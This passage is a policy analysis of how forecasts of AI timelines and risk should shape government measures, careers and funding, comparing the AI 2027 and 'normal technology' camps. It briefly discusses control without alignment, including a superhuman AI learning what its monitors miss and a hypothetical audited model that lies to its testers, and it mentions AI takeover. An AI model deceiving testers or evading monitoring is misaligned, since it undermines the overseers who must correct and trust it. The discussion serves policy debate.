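The available options affect the recommendation through C and f. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker learns little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that 20%. The person who gives the higher probability may even have less reason to act. For example, a pessimist might put the risk at 20% but think a proposed safety rule would remove only a thousandth of it, while a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% but thinks the rule would remove half. The pessimist then expects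 the rule to lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points, and the sceptic expects 0.06. If they agree on L, the rule is worth three times as much to the sceptic. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a particular policy.

Constraints can prevent someone from doing what the formula supports. The head of an AI company and a research funder cannot act equally fast, and a ministry may have money for only two of the five measures above the threshold. People also differ in how they feel about risk. A household may pay $450 a year to insure against a one in a thousand chance of losing $300,000, an expected loss of only $300, because losing that much would ruin it. A government that thinks about catastrophes in the same way should accept precautions that cost somewhat more than p × f × L. But if a precaution might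 go badly wrong, caution could be a reason against it.

When two people recommend different actions, we can check whether their forecasts explain the disagreement by asking each what they would do with the other's probability. Suppose an official puts a risk at 5% and would act on anything above 1%, while an investor puts it at 2% and would act only above 10%. The official would still act at 2%, and the investor would still refuse at 5%, so agreeing on either forecast would not settle what to do. They should discuss the downsides of each choice and what each of them values.

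### Disputed and very small probabilities

So far we have assumed that someone can supply a usable p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny this for existential risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Physicists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining theory with data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. That leaves subjective judgements, which vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

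Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records would not help us decide whom to believe about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first outscore the second under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So if the action threshold is 0.1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says one in a million, we cannot tell from their past scores which side of the threshold the truth is on.

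Their objection is also political. They think that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a number based on someone's intuition does not provide one. They do not object when companies or private individuals use such forecasts.

The argument about track records seems correct to me, but it does not support inaction. A government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide, and if it does nothing because it thinks the precaution is not worth the cost, it is implicitly judging that p is below C / (fL). A range may be enough. If every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold, the exact figure does not affect the decision. The political objection still applies to costly measures whose threshold is inside the range, because the people who pay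 for them can point to credible forecasters who think the money is wasted.

A separate problem arises when p is extremely small and L extremely large. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him of telling the truth, he can name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive. The threshold C / (fL) has the same weakness, since it approaches zero as L grows. If L is a trillion times C and f is one half, the threshold is two in a trillion. Almost any forecast would then justify almost any precaution, including many that conflict with each other.

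The sceptics' 0.12%, about one in 830, is not tiny in this sense, and governments often act on risks of that size. Jones mentions that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to including everyone who might ever live in L. They argue that this implies we should reduce existential risk even if people now alive must make extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments therefore cannot base their policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. If L includes only what that analysis counts, the threshold stays high enough for the forecasts to matter.

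Another remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how we describe the risk. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, we would take a 1% risk of catastrophe seriously. If we divided the same risk into twenty separate routes, each with a one in two thousand chance, we would ignore all of them.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

*Minimax regret* is a rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that future. We choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a precaution costs 40 and would prevent a loss of 100 if AI is dangerous.

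| Option | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 |

If AI is harmless, someone who took the precaution has wasted 40. If AI is dangerous, someone who did nothing has lost 60 more than necessary. Minimax regret therefore favours the precaution. In a choice like this one, the possible regrets are C and L − C, so the rule favours acting whenever C is less than half of L. By the threshold formula, that is the right policy for someone who thinks p is 50%. At a cost of 40 the ordinary threshold would be 40%, so even the concerned group of 2023 should refuse the precaution. Minimax regret appeals to people who cannot agree on p, but they may end up acting on a probability that neither side accepts.

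The answer can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the government could also subsidise faster AI development, which would bring a gain of 30 if AI is harmless and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous. The best result in the harmless future is now a gain of 30, so the largest regret from the precaution rises to 70. Doing nothing still has a largest regret of 60 and now ranks first. The subsidy ranks last, with a largest regret of 160, but adding it reverses the order of the other two.

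People often make much the same argument informally when they say we should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues reply that some of the harms of preparing too much are easy to miss. Rules that small firms cannot afford to follow may favour large ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. They add that, taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

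In *robust decision making*, analysts start with a set of possible plans and test each one against many different futures. They identify the conditions under which each plan fails and look for a plan that does reasonably well in all or most of the futures. Forecasters do not have to agree on which future is most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for AI. Their example is building a government's capacity to evaluate AI systems, which they expect to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

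Even here, analysts have to make some judgements about probability, because they choose which futures to include. No plan will do well in every conceivable future, but leaving out the extreme ones in effect gives them a probability of zero. Analysts also have to decide what counts as doing reasonably well, which depends on values.

A robust plan can also fall far short of the best one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100. A cheap measure costing 0.05 would remove half the risk, and an expensive one costing 5 would remove 95% of it. The sceptics expect a net gain of 0.01 from the cheap measure and a net loss of about 4.9 from the expensive one. The concerned group expects net gains of about 10 and 14. Both groups can support the cheap measure, so it is the robust choice. But if the concerned group is right and the government can afford only one of the two, choosing the cheap measure gives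 up an expected gain of about 4.

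## Comparing the policies the forecasters support

We can compare what two forecasts recommend by asking each forecaster which policies on a list they would adopt and how much they would give up for each one. Both may support a policy about equally, both may support it but one may consider it indispensable and the other only useful, or only one may support it. The two camps of 2025 have published enough, separately and together, for us to find examples of all three.

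### Policies both camps support

In their joint Asterisk essay, the two camps set out six policy positions alongside their predictions. They agree that nobody has solved AI alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. They want more research on it, but they also want safeguards that would still work if the research failed. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also say no current AI should have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or a government's decisions.

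The camps would also require the developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors would evaluate each system during and after training, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments would gain enough technical expertise to follow the industry and help test its models. Both camps think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use them against cyber-attacks. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve their own AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this process would produce superintelligence, but they agree that rapid secret progress could be catastrophic.

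Narayanan and Kapoor gave up little by signing the joint essay. Seven months earlier, they had sorted proposals for dealing with AI risks into four categories and called three of them "no regret" because the measures would help however AI develops. These measures included transparency requirements, research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, all of which reappear in the joint essay. They also included support for the free press and fair labour markets, since AI is not the only shock modern societies face.

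The camps have different reasons for wanting the same measures. AI 2027 predicts that AI companies will automate their own research, and outsiders would need to know quickly if one succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI, and they want governments to collect better evidence.

Most of the shared measures are also fairly cheap. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, defends preparing for rapid AI progress by pointing out that people buy fire extinguishers without expecting their houses to burn down. This is a good argument for measures that are worth taking even if rapid progress is unlikely, but not for drastic measures that make sense only if it is likely.

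Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, give another reason to prepare that applies even without a rapid takeoff. If AI causes disruption and governments have no plan, public anger may push them into badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the same institute, contains a longer list. "Low-regret" is probably more accurate than "no regret", since even an audit takes time that people could spend on something else.

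### Policies only one camp supports

Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth category contains measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. These measures would encourage competition, including through open models that anyone can download and modify, and divide oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously for now, while governments get better at changing course.

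They recommend these policies because they worry most about people who use AI for their own ends. Those people might be terrorists, but the most common case they have in mind is a company whose practices make inequality worse. They want society to have *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. A defence that depends on restricting access fails as soon as someone leaks a model or trains an equally good one. Nonproliferation also leaves many applications relying on the same few models, so a single flaw can affect them all. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

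Kapoor and Narayanan give more examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A government could reduce the risk of a biological attack by improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. It could reduce the risk of cyber-attacks by paying for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids. They think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access to the best models gains only a few months.

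In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali applies old remedies for concentrated market power to the cloud computing industry, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the market. American governments regulated railways' prices when railways controlled 90% of coal transport. Ali suggests that governments could now require cloud companies to treat customers equally, or break the companies up if necessary.

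Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions on AI companies. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it is precautionary, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, they consider American controls on chip exports modest. They also think voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders useful time.

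The AI 2027 team wants something much more drastic. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario about what the team calls Plan A. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that neither had to fear that the other would cut corners and race ahead.

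Rodriguez and Cox published an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in which Kokotajlo explains how this could work. AI research would continue at a more ordinary pace, without the rapid loop of self-improvement, and companies could no longer keep their research secret. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what other countries were doing. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The monitoring hardware would at first cost a few billion dollars, and might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The plan's authors give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

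Plan A differs somewhat from the policies Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to their opponents. They assume that a defence against superintelligence has to concentrate power and put AI under central control, but the AI Futures Project wants to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Making companies reveal their research would also spread knowledge that nonproliferation tries to contain. Plan A mainly restricts how fast the most advanced AI improves.

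Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections still apply, since the plan is precautionary and needs an unusual amount of international cooperation. But their point about responsibility applies mainly to misuse, where the company that built a chatbot is not directly responsible for what a criminal does with it. A company that loses control of its own AI is directly responsible, so a rule that restricts AI companies would restrict the right people.

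The two camps also disagree about whether anyone could enforce such a plan for long. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Kokotajlo's team thinks that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. The covert project would have far less computing power, but Plan A also holds the open projects back. Over fourteen years, training could become cheap enough for a small group to build the systems that the large companies had agreed not to build. How soon this happens depends on how fast algorithms improve, which the plan tries to slow.

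Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast implies that a delay would reduce economic growth less than we might expect. They think the benefits of AI depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations adapt to it. If so, the economy could keep growing for years as people made better use of existing models, even if new ones improved slowly. Kokotajlo's team also thinks that today's AI alone would, over some twenty years, transform society about as much as the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor could still oppose the delay because they consider the danger too speculative to justify restricting anyone, but lost economic growth would be a weaker reason to oppose it.

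### Alignment as a useful or an indispensable measure

Both camps support alignment research but would rely on it to different degrees. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. An organisation can limit a system's access and test it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Existing financial controls and safety rules provide further protection. Some systems may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a system's internals, and that better AI makes deception easier to detect.

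Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree that such controls help with weaker systems. They expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think alignment is extremely important for strong AGI. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project had already disputed the claim that control without alignment is enough.

Suppose a company has not solved alignment, but its monitoring has caught every attempt by its AI to break the rules. If the AI is less capable than human experts, both camps could accept its continued use in jobs where a mistake would not be catastrophic. If it is strong AGI, AI 2027 suggests that the monitoring would deserve little confidence, because a system much cleverer than its monitors might have learned what they miss. On Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the monitoring's record would still be a good reason to trust it.

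While AI stays below that level, the camps can agree about how to use it and still disagree about how urgently to work on alignment. Under the AI 2027 forecast, alignment research has to succeed before strong AGI exists, and nobody knows how long that research will take. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A and gained a decade.

### Robust and timeline-contingent policies

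Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) The researchers call a policy robust if it is worth having whenever transformative AI arrives, even if it comes through a completely different technology. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI progress, and forums for international coordination. These are nearly the same as the joint essay's proposals on government expertise. These policies remain useful because skilled evaluators can move to a new kind of AI when the old one goes out of date.

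Sarma and colleagues call other policies timeline-contingent because these make sense only if AGI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on a short timeline, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers depends on a longer one. The researchers ask decision-makers to state such assumptions openly and reconsider the policies as evidence comes in.

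They also weigh the case for planning as though timelines are short. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and monitoring that it can still use. But badly designed rules could prevent people from using today's AI for defence, and money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones.

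This comparison works best for measures that take effect quickly. A programme that needs ten years to train its experts may be a good investment if AGI arrives in 2050 but useless if it arrives in 2028. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that much of the preparation they recommend would then come too late. They conclude that governments should begin at once with the measures they can carry out fastest.

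Sarma and colleagues use different timelines for different policies. For security, they would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, without waiting for it to be widely used. For jobs, they would respond to measured effects on employment and wages, but a government would have to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance beforehand because the legislation takes years.

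They would continue to support American AI research and computing infrastructure whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting is expensive and could let competitors get ahead. This policy is robust only to disagreement about dates. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may think that speeding up AI research brings the danger closer, and Plan A would slow it down. We therefore have to ask which disagreements a policy is robust to, since one that works equally well for AGI in 2030 and in 2050 may still divide people who disagree about takeoff or about whether anyone could control the result.

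### Whether timelines matter to policy at all

Some campaigners for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI think that timelines hardly matter. They believe the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for years. They argue that a pause would make sense whether the danger was three years away or fifteen, because the case for it does not depend on exactly how advanced AI is. They also say that a plan that has to change with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with.

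They also think forecasts can lead people to make worse choices. Someone who treats the median date for AGI as a deadline may abandon a project that would reach its full effect in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one, which is likely to be worse. But the original project might have done some good before the median date, and AGI may well arrive later.

Other researchers defend a more limited version of the argument. They think moving the median from six years away to fifteen makes little difference to what we should do. But if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%, they would change their strategy substantially. They would rather argue about takeoff than timelines, because takeoff matters more to how dangerous AI is. Sarma and colleagues similarly describe the gap between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as "a distinction of limited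 operational consequence".

That gap does matter to anyone who wants to influence the American government, because the current presidential term ends in January 2029. If AGI arrives in 2027, the present administration will make the key decisions. A campaigner who expects this has to persuade people already in office, while one who expects AGI in 2030 could work on the next election. Kokotajlo gave both periods a substantial chance, so a campaigner who accepts his forecast should prepare for both.

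Other plans also depend on whether AGI is likely to arrive before a particular date, such as an election or a graduation. Public statements made about AI in 2025 will have more influence if decision-makers still remember them. A student who starts a long course of study may miss the most important years if timelines are short, and safety research on today's models will be more useful if the decisive systems resemble them. A plan that doesn't depend on such a date may not need to change if the median forecast moves by a few years.

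The case for a pause also assumes that the risk is high. People who accept this can support a pause even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor would not support one whatever the timeline, because they currently regard the danger as speculative and think gentler measures can deal with it. Forecasts of what happens after AGI therefore matter to policy, even if timelines do not.

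### How much the camps have agreed to

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work for the policies the camps disagree about. Restricting powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, while releasing it widely would spread power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A policy halfway between the two can have the disadvantages of both. For example, if a government licenses large developers but exempts small ones and allows them to publish their models, the licence helps the largest companies keep out competitors, and a small developer can still release a dangerous model.

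Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their newsletter that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two forecasts, because each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and someone who takes half of each may contradict themselves. They accept compromise on research funding, where a government can divide its money between questions that matter to each camp. A government cannot divide the decision to publish a model in the same way, and it cannot easily reverse that decision because, as they note, nobody can control the further spread of an open model. Their advice to be ready to change course is therefore hard to apply to open release, one of the main policies they favour.

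The shared proposals avoid this problem partly by leaving the difficult details open.

| Shared proposal | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | How much should companies and governments spend on it? |
| No AI control of critical systems | What would an AI have to prove before people trusted it with them? |
| Transparency and audits | What happens to a company that fails an audit? |
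| Government expertise | May officials stop a company from training or releasing a model? |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Does this include the most powerful open models? |
| Watching for secret rapid progress | What should a government do if it finds some? |

AI 2027 partly answers the second question in a footnote, which says it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI and deciding how to use it will remain work for humans. The camp that is more afraid of AI may therefore also be more willing to give it authority in the long run.

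The camps may also use the same word for measures that differ greatly in strictness. In the joint essay, transparency means that companies reveal their safety measures, incidents, test results and the general trend of their AI's capabilities. Under Plan A, they would also have to open up their research. A minister who promised "transparency" could please both camps and later find that they had expected different laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) identifies the same problem with the term "artificial intelligence". Some people in AI policy use it to mean systems that will soon do all human cognitive work, while others think such systems are impossible or refuse to take the idea seriously.

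### Incompletely theorized agreement

People can support the same policy for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Two people may vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, one because they value nature for its own sake and the other because the species might yield a medicine. Judges can likewise agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a general theory of law.

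In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend such agreements for AI policy. They propose that researchers who emphasise AI's near-term harms and those who emphasise its long-term effects work together on particular policies while keeping their own views.

Forecasters can agree on policy even when one rejects the other's whole theory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Its reason is that the United States must not slow its own defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. Both sides could therefore oppose the same restriction on AI companies. They might disagree about a law that kept powerful AI in Western hands, because the paper considers Western control critical, while Narayanan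 and Kapoor think that rival states can catch up within months.

Such an agreement can break down when people apply it to a case they did not discuss. Suppose both camps supported an audit, and the auditors find a model that lies to its testers, although the company's monitoring has caught every lie so far. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the lying as a fault to repair, while AI 2027 might call for the company to stop training anything more capable. The auditors cannot decide what to recommend without judging whether monitoring will still work on the next model, a question the camps had agreed to leave aside.

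New evidence can also remove one side's reason for taking part. If the AI 2027 camp became convinced that a rapid takeoff was impossible, they would have less reason to pay for a system that watches for one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. If that happened, they might stop supporting open models and ask for stricter audits than the camps had agreed on.

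A shared policy may also fail because neither side pushes hard enough for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that even the relatively easy measures would be a huge challenge in practice. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that the US federal government has taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. They blame a political system in which many people can block or delay a law. The president can restrict AI companies without waiting for Congress, so the measures the camps disagree about may be easier to adopt than those they both support.

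## Comparing how the forecasters would spend time and money

Two people who support the same laws may still give opposite advice to a student choosing between a job and a doctorate. A doctorate that ends in 2032 may be useful if AGI arrives in 2045 but not if it arrives in 2030. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Miles Brundage argues that better estimates of the date would help less than people think, because the right actions are mostly the same whatever the timeline. His argument is more plausible for laws than for careers, grants and research agendas.

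Careers and grants are more sensitive to the date partly because of *lead time*, which is how long an action takes to have its effect. Money often can't shorten lead time much, since a researcher needs years of training and a crop trial needs a whole growing season. Careers and grants also depend on *leverage*, which is how much a unit of effort achieves if a given scenario is true. An hour of safety research may achieve more in a scenario where few other people have time to do any.

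### A choice between two projects

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. Project S tests the safeguards on today's AI models and produces results within months. Project L trains new researchers and has no effect for five years. Each project's benefit, in arbitrary units, depends on when transformative AI arrives.

| Project | AI arrives within five years | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
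| S | 10 | 2 |
| L | 0 | 12 |

L yields nothing if AI arrives early because its lead time is too long. S yields less if AI arrives late because other people would have run most of the tests anyway, and the models she tested will be long out of date by then.

If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected benefit of S is 10p + 2(1 − p), and that of L is 12(1 − p). Both equal 6 when p is 50%. L has the higher expected benefit at 20% (9.6, compared with 3.6 for S), and S has the higher expected benefit at 60% (6.8, compared with 4.8 for L).

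Ord's forecast gives a probability of roughly 20% for the next five years, so a researcher who accepted it should clearly choose L. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time had a median of 2030, which put the probability close to 50%, the point at which the two options would be equally good for her.

She may also be able to change the projects. If she shortened the training so that L yielded 4 under early arrival, the probability of early arrival at which the projects tie would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and L would be the better choice under more forecasts.

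Lead times also affect how selective a funder can be. A funder who wants an organisation to exist before 2028 may have to back founders who are good but not ideal, while one who expects AGI in the 2040s can spend two years looking for better ones.

### Dividing a budget

A researcher has to pick one job, but a funder can support both kinds of work. Suppose a share x of the budget goes to work that pays off if AI arrives early, and the rest to work that pays off if it arrives late. Let k be the leverage of early scenarios relative to late ones. Returns usually diminish as spending rises, and a common way to represent this is with a logarithm, so that each doubling of the money brings the same extra benefit. The funder then maximises

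p × k × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

At the best division, moving a dollar from one kind of work to the other makes no difference, which means that

pk / x = (1 − p) / (1 − x)

Solving for x gives pk / (pk + 1 − p). Each scenario therefore receives money in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage. The table shows the share that goes to early scenarios.

| Leverage of early scenarios relative to late ones | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 50% |
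|---|---|---|
| One third | 8% | 25% |
| Equal | 20% | 50% |
| Three times | 43% | 75% |

If early scenarios have three times the leverage, someone who gives them a 20% chance should spend 43% of the budget on them, and someone who gives them a 50% chance should spend 75%. Both would fund the same kinds of work in different proportions, including quick tests and the training of new researchers, because the first dollars spent on a neglected scenario do a lot of good.

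If the two forecasters compromised by spending 60% of the budget on early scenarios, each would lose only about as much expected benefit as from a 5 or 6% cut in that budget.

The table also shows that people's views on leverage can matter more than their forecasts. Someone who thinks early arrival is 50% likely but that late scenarios have three times the leverage should spend 25% on early ones. That is less than the 43% someone should spend if they think early arrival is only 20% likely but that early scenarios have three times the leverage. We therefore can't infer a funder's timeline from what they fund.

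### Keeping slow projects under broad timelines

In his Forethought essay, Ord asks how to plan when nobody can know the date, and he warns against two mistakes. The first is choosing a convenient forecast, as a minister may do when he hears that experts disagree and adopts whichever credible timeline suits him. Ord compares him to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and changes nothing, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The second is waiting for the uncertainty to go away, since by then only crude measures may be left.

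Ord therefore wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge enough, and that some have gone further and are betting on short timelines. Those who do may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or writing a book.

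A book takes about five years to have much influence, from planning it to persuading readers. On Ord's forecast, a new book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He has since met many people who say the book led them into the field. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people.

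These cases show how much a slow project can achieve, but both began when AI was much further from human level, so we can't infer from them how likely a new one is to finish in time.

The 80% figure also accounts only for lead time. Suppose the alternative to the book is a quick project that brings the same benefit no matter when AI arrives, apart from any difference in leverage. The book then has to be better than that project by the following factors to be worth writing.

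| Chance that AI arrives first | Equal leverage | Early scenarios have three times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. That seems reasonable on a 20% forecast, but on a 50% forecast with threefold leverage, a slow project would have to be four times as good as the quick one to remain the best option, and far fewer would be.

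A long timeline also means that AI will arrive in a different world. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry, China may have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment from AI may have made the public much more willing to regulate it. Someone who takes a long timeline seriously should be more open to plans that are politically unfeasible today. They should be less willing to compromise their values to please the people now in power, and should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for ten years. Ord adds that they should spend less time on the daily AI news.

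### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The case for concentrating on short timelines can hold even if they are unlikely. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney separates the probability of each timeline from its leverage, and gives several reasons to think that short timelines have more leverage.

If AI arrives within a few years, few people will have had a chance to work on safety, so each will contribute more. They can also plan better, because they already know roughly which companies and methods will matter. Even if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from AI arriving unusually soon, before anyone has prepared. Finally, a person who prepares for 2028 can make a new plan in 2029 if nothing has happened, but a person who prepares for 2040 can't go back and do the urgent work if AI comes early.

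The point about changing plans is the hardest to answer, since it applies even if there is only a modest chance of early arrival. Its proponents add that urgent work tends to stay useful if AI comes late, because the researchers gain skills they can apply to later problems. However, some slow projects can't wait. Delaney mentions building a community, which takes years and nobody can rush at the end.

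Trevor Levin applies similar reasoning to a career choice in *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree, which would make her 40% more effective each year she works until the end of 2036. If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the choices are equally valuable, because five years of work with the degree would achieve as much as seven years without it (5 × 1.4 = 7).

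Levin thinks it is better to ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI than when AI will reach some level of ability. He takes his figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives AI research an even chance of being fully automated by March 2031 but places 60% of the importance after 2032. Levin then multiplies each period's share of the importance by a rough estimate of leverage and scales the results to add up to 100%.

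| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

We can compare the choices by adding up the shares for the years she would work, leaving out the years after 2036, when the degree no longer matters. Before the adjustment, the degree is better, by 63 to 60, because she misses the first 15% but is 40% more effective over the next 45%. After the adjustment, starting work at once is better, by 87 to about 60. The degree would then have to double her effectiveness to make up for the missed years.

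Levin warns that his leverage figures may be completely wrong, since he adapted them from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But with the other leverage figures unchanged, starting work is the better choice if effort before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of effort in the following eight years, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a factor of three. It depends more on the assumption that an untrained newcomer can contribute usefully in 2027, which may be false for some jobs.

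### Why longer timelines may offer more leverage

Delaney also gives reasons on the other side. Many people who work on AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some work, such as negotiating a treaty, involves steps that have to happen in a fixed order. An American campaigner who expects no help from the Trump administration may achieve more by planning for its successors. Longer timelines may also leave people better prepared to use advanced AI well, although China is then more likely to lead its development.

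Two forecasters with identical timelines could plan for different decades because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely may concentrate on the early years, as we saw. But someone who thinks it is very likely may regard the early scenarios as lost and concentrate on the late ones, where there might be time to succeed.

Delaney finds the reasons to act on short timelines a little stronger. He suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. For Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay, that is early 2029. For Ord's own forecast, it is about 2033, if we draw a straight line between the two probabilities he gives. This rule puts their planning dates four years apart, compared with eight years for their medians.

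Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, because in theory we should weigh the effects of an action across all timelines. He also thinks people should specialise even if they agree on the forecast. Someone who already works at a leading AI company is well placed to help if AI arrives next year, while a secondary-school student is not.

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether short timelines offer more leverage. They compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, so we should multiply the reduction in risk by the value of that future.

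They estimate that this value is 30 to 50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, because takeoff would probably be slower and institutions would have more time to stop a small group from seizing power. The value is lower in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore work on the 2027 scenario instead only if they could reduce the risk there by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

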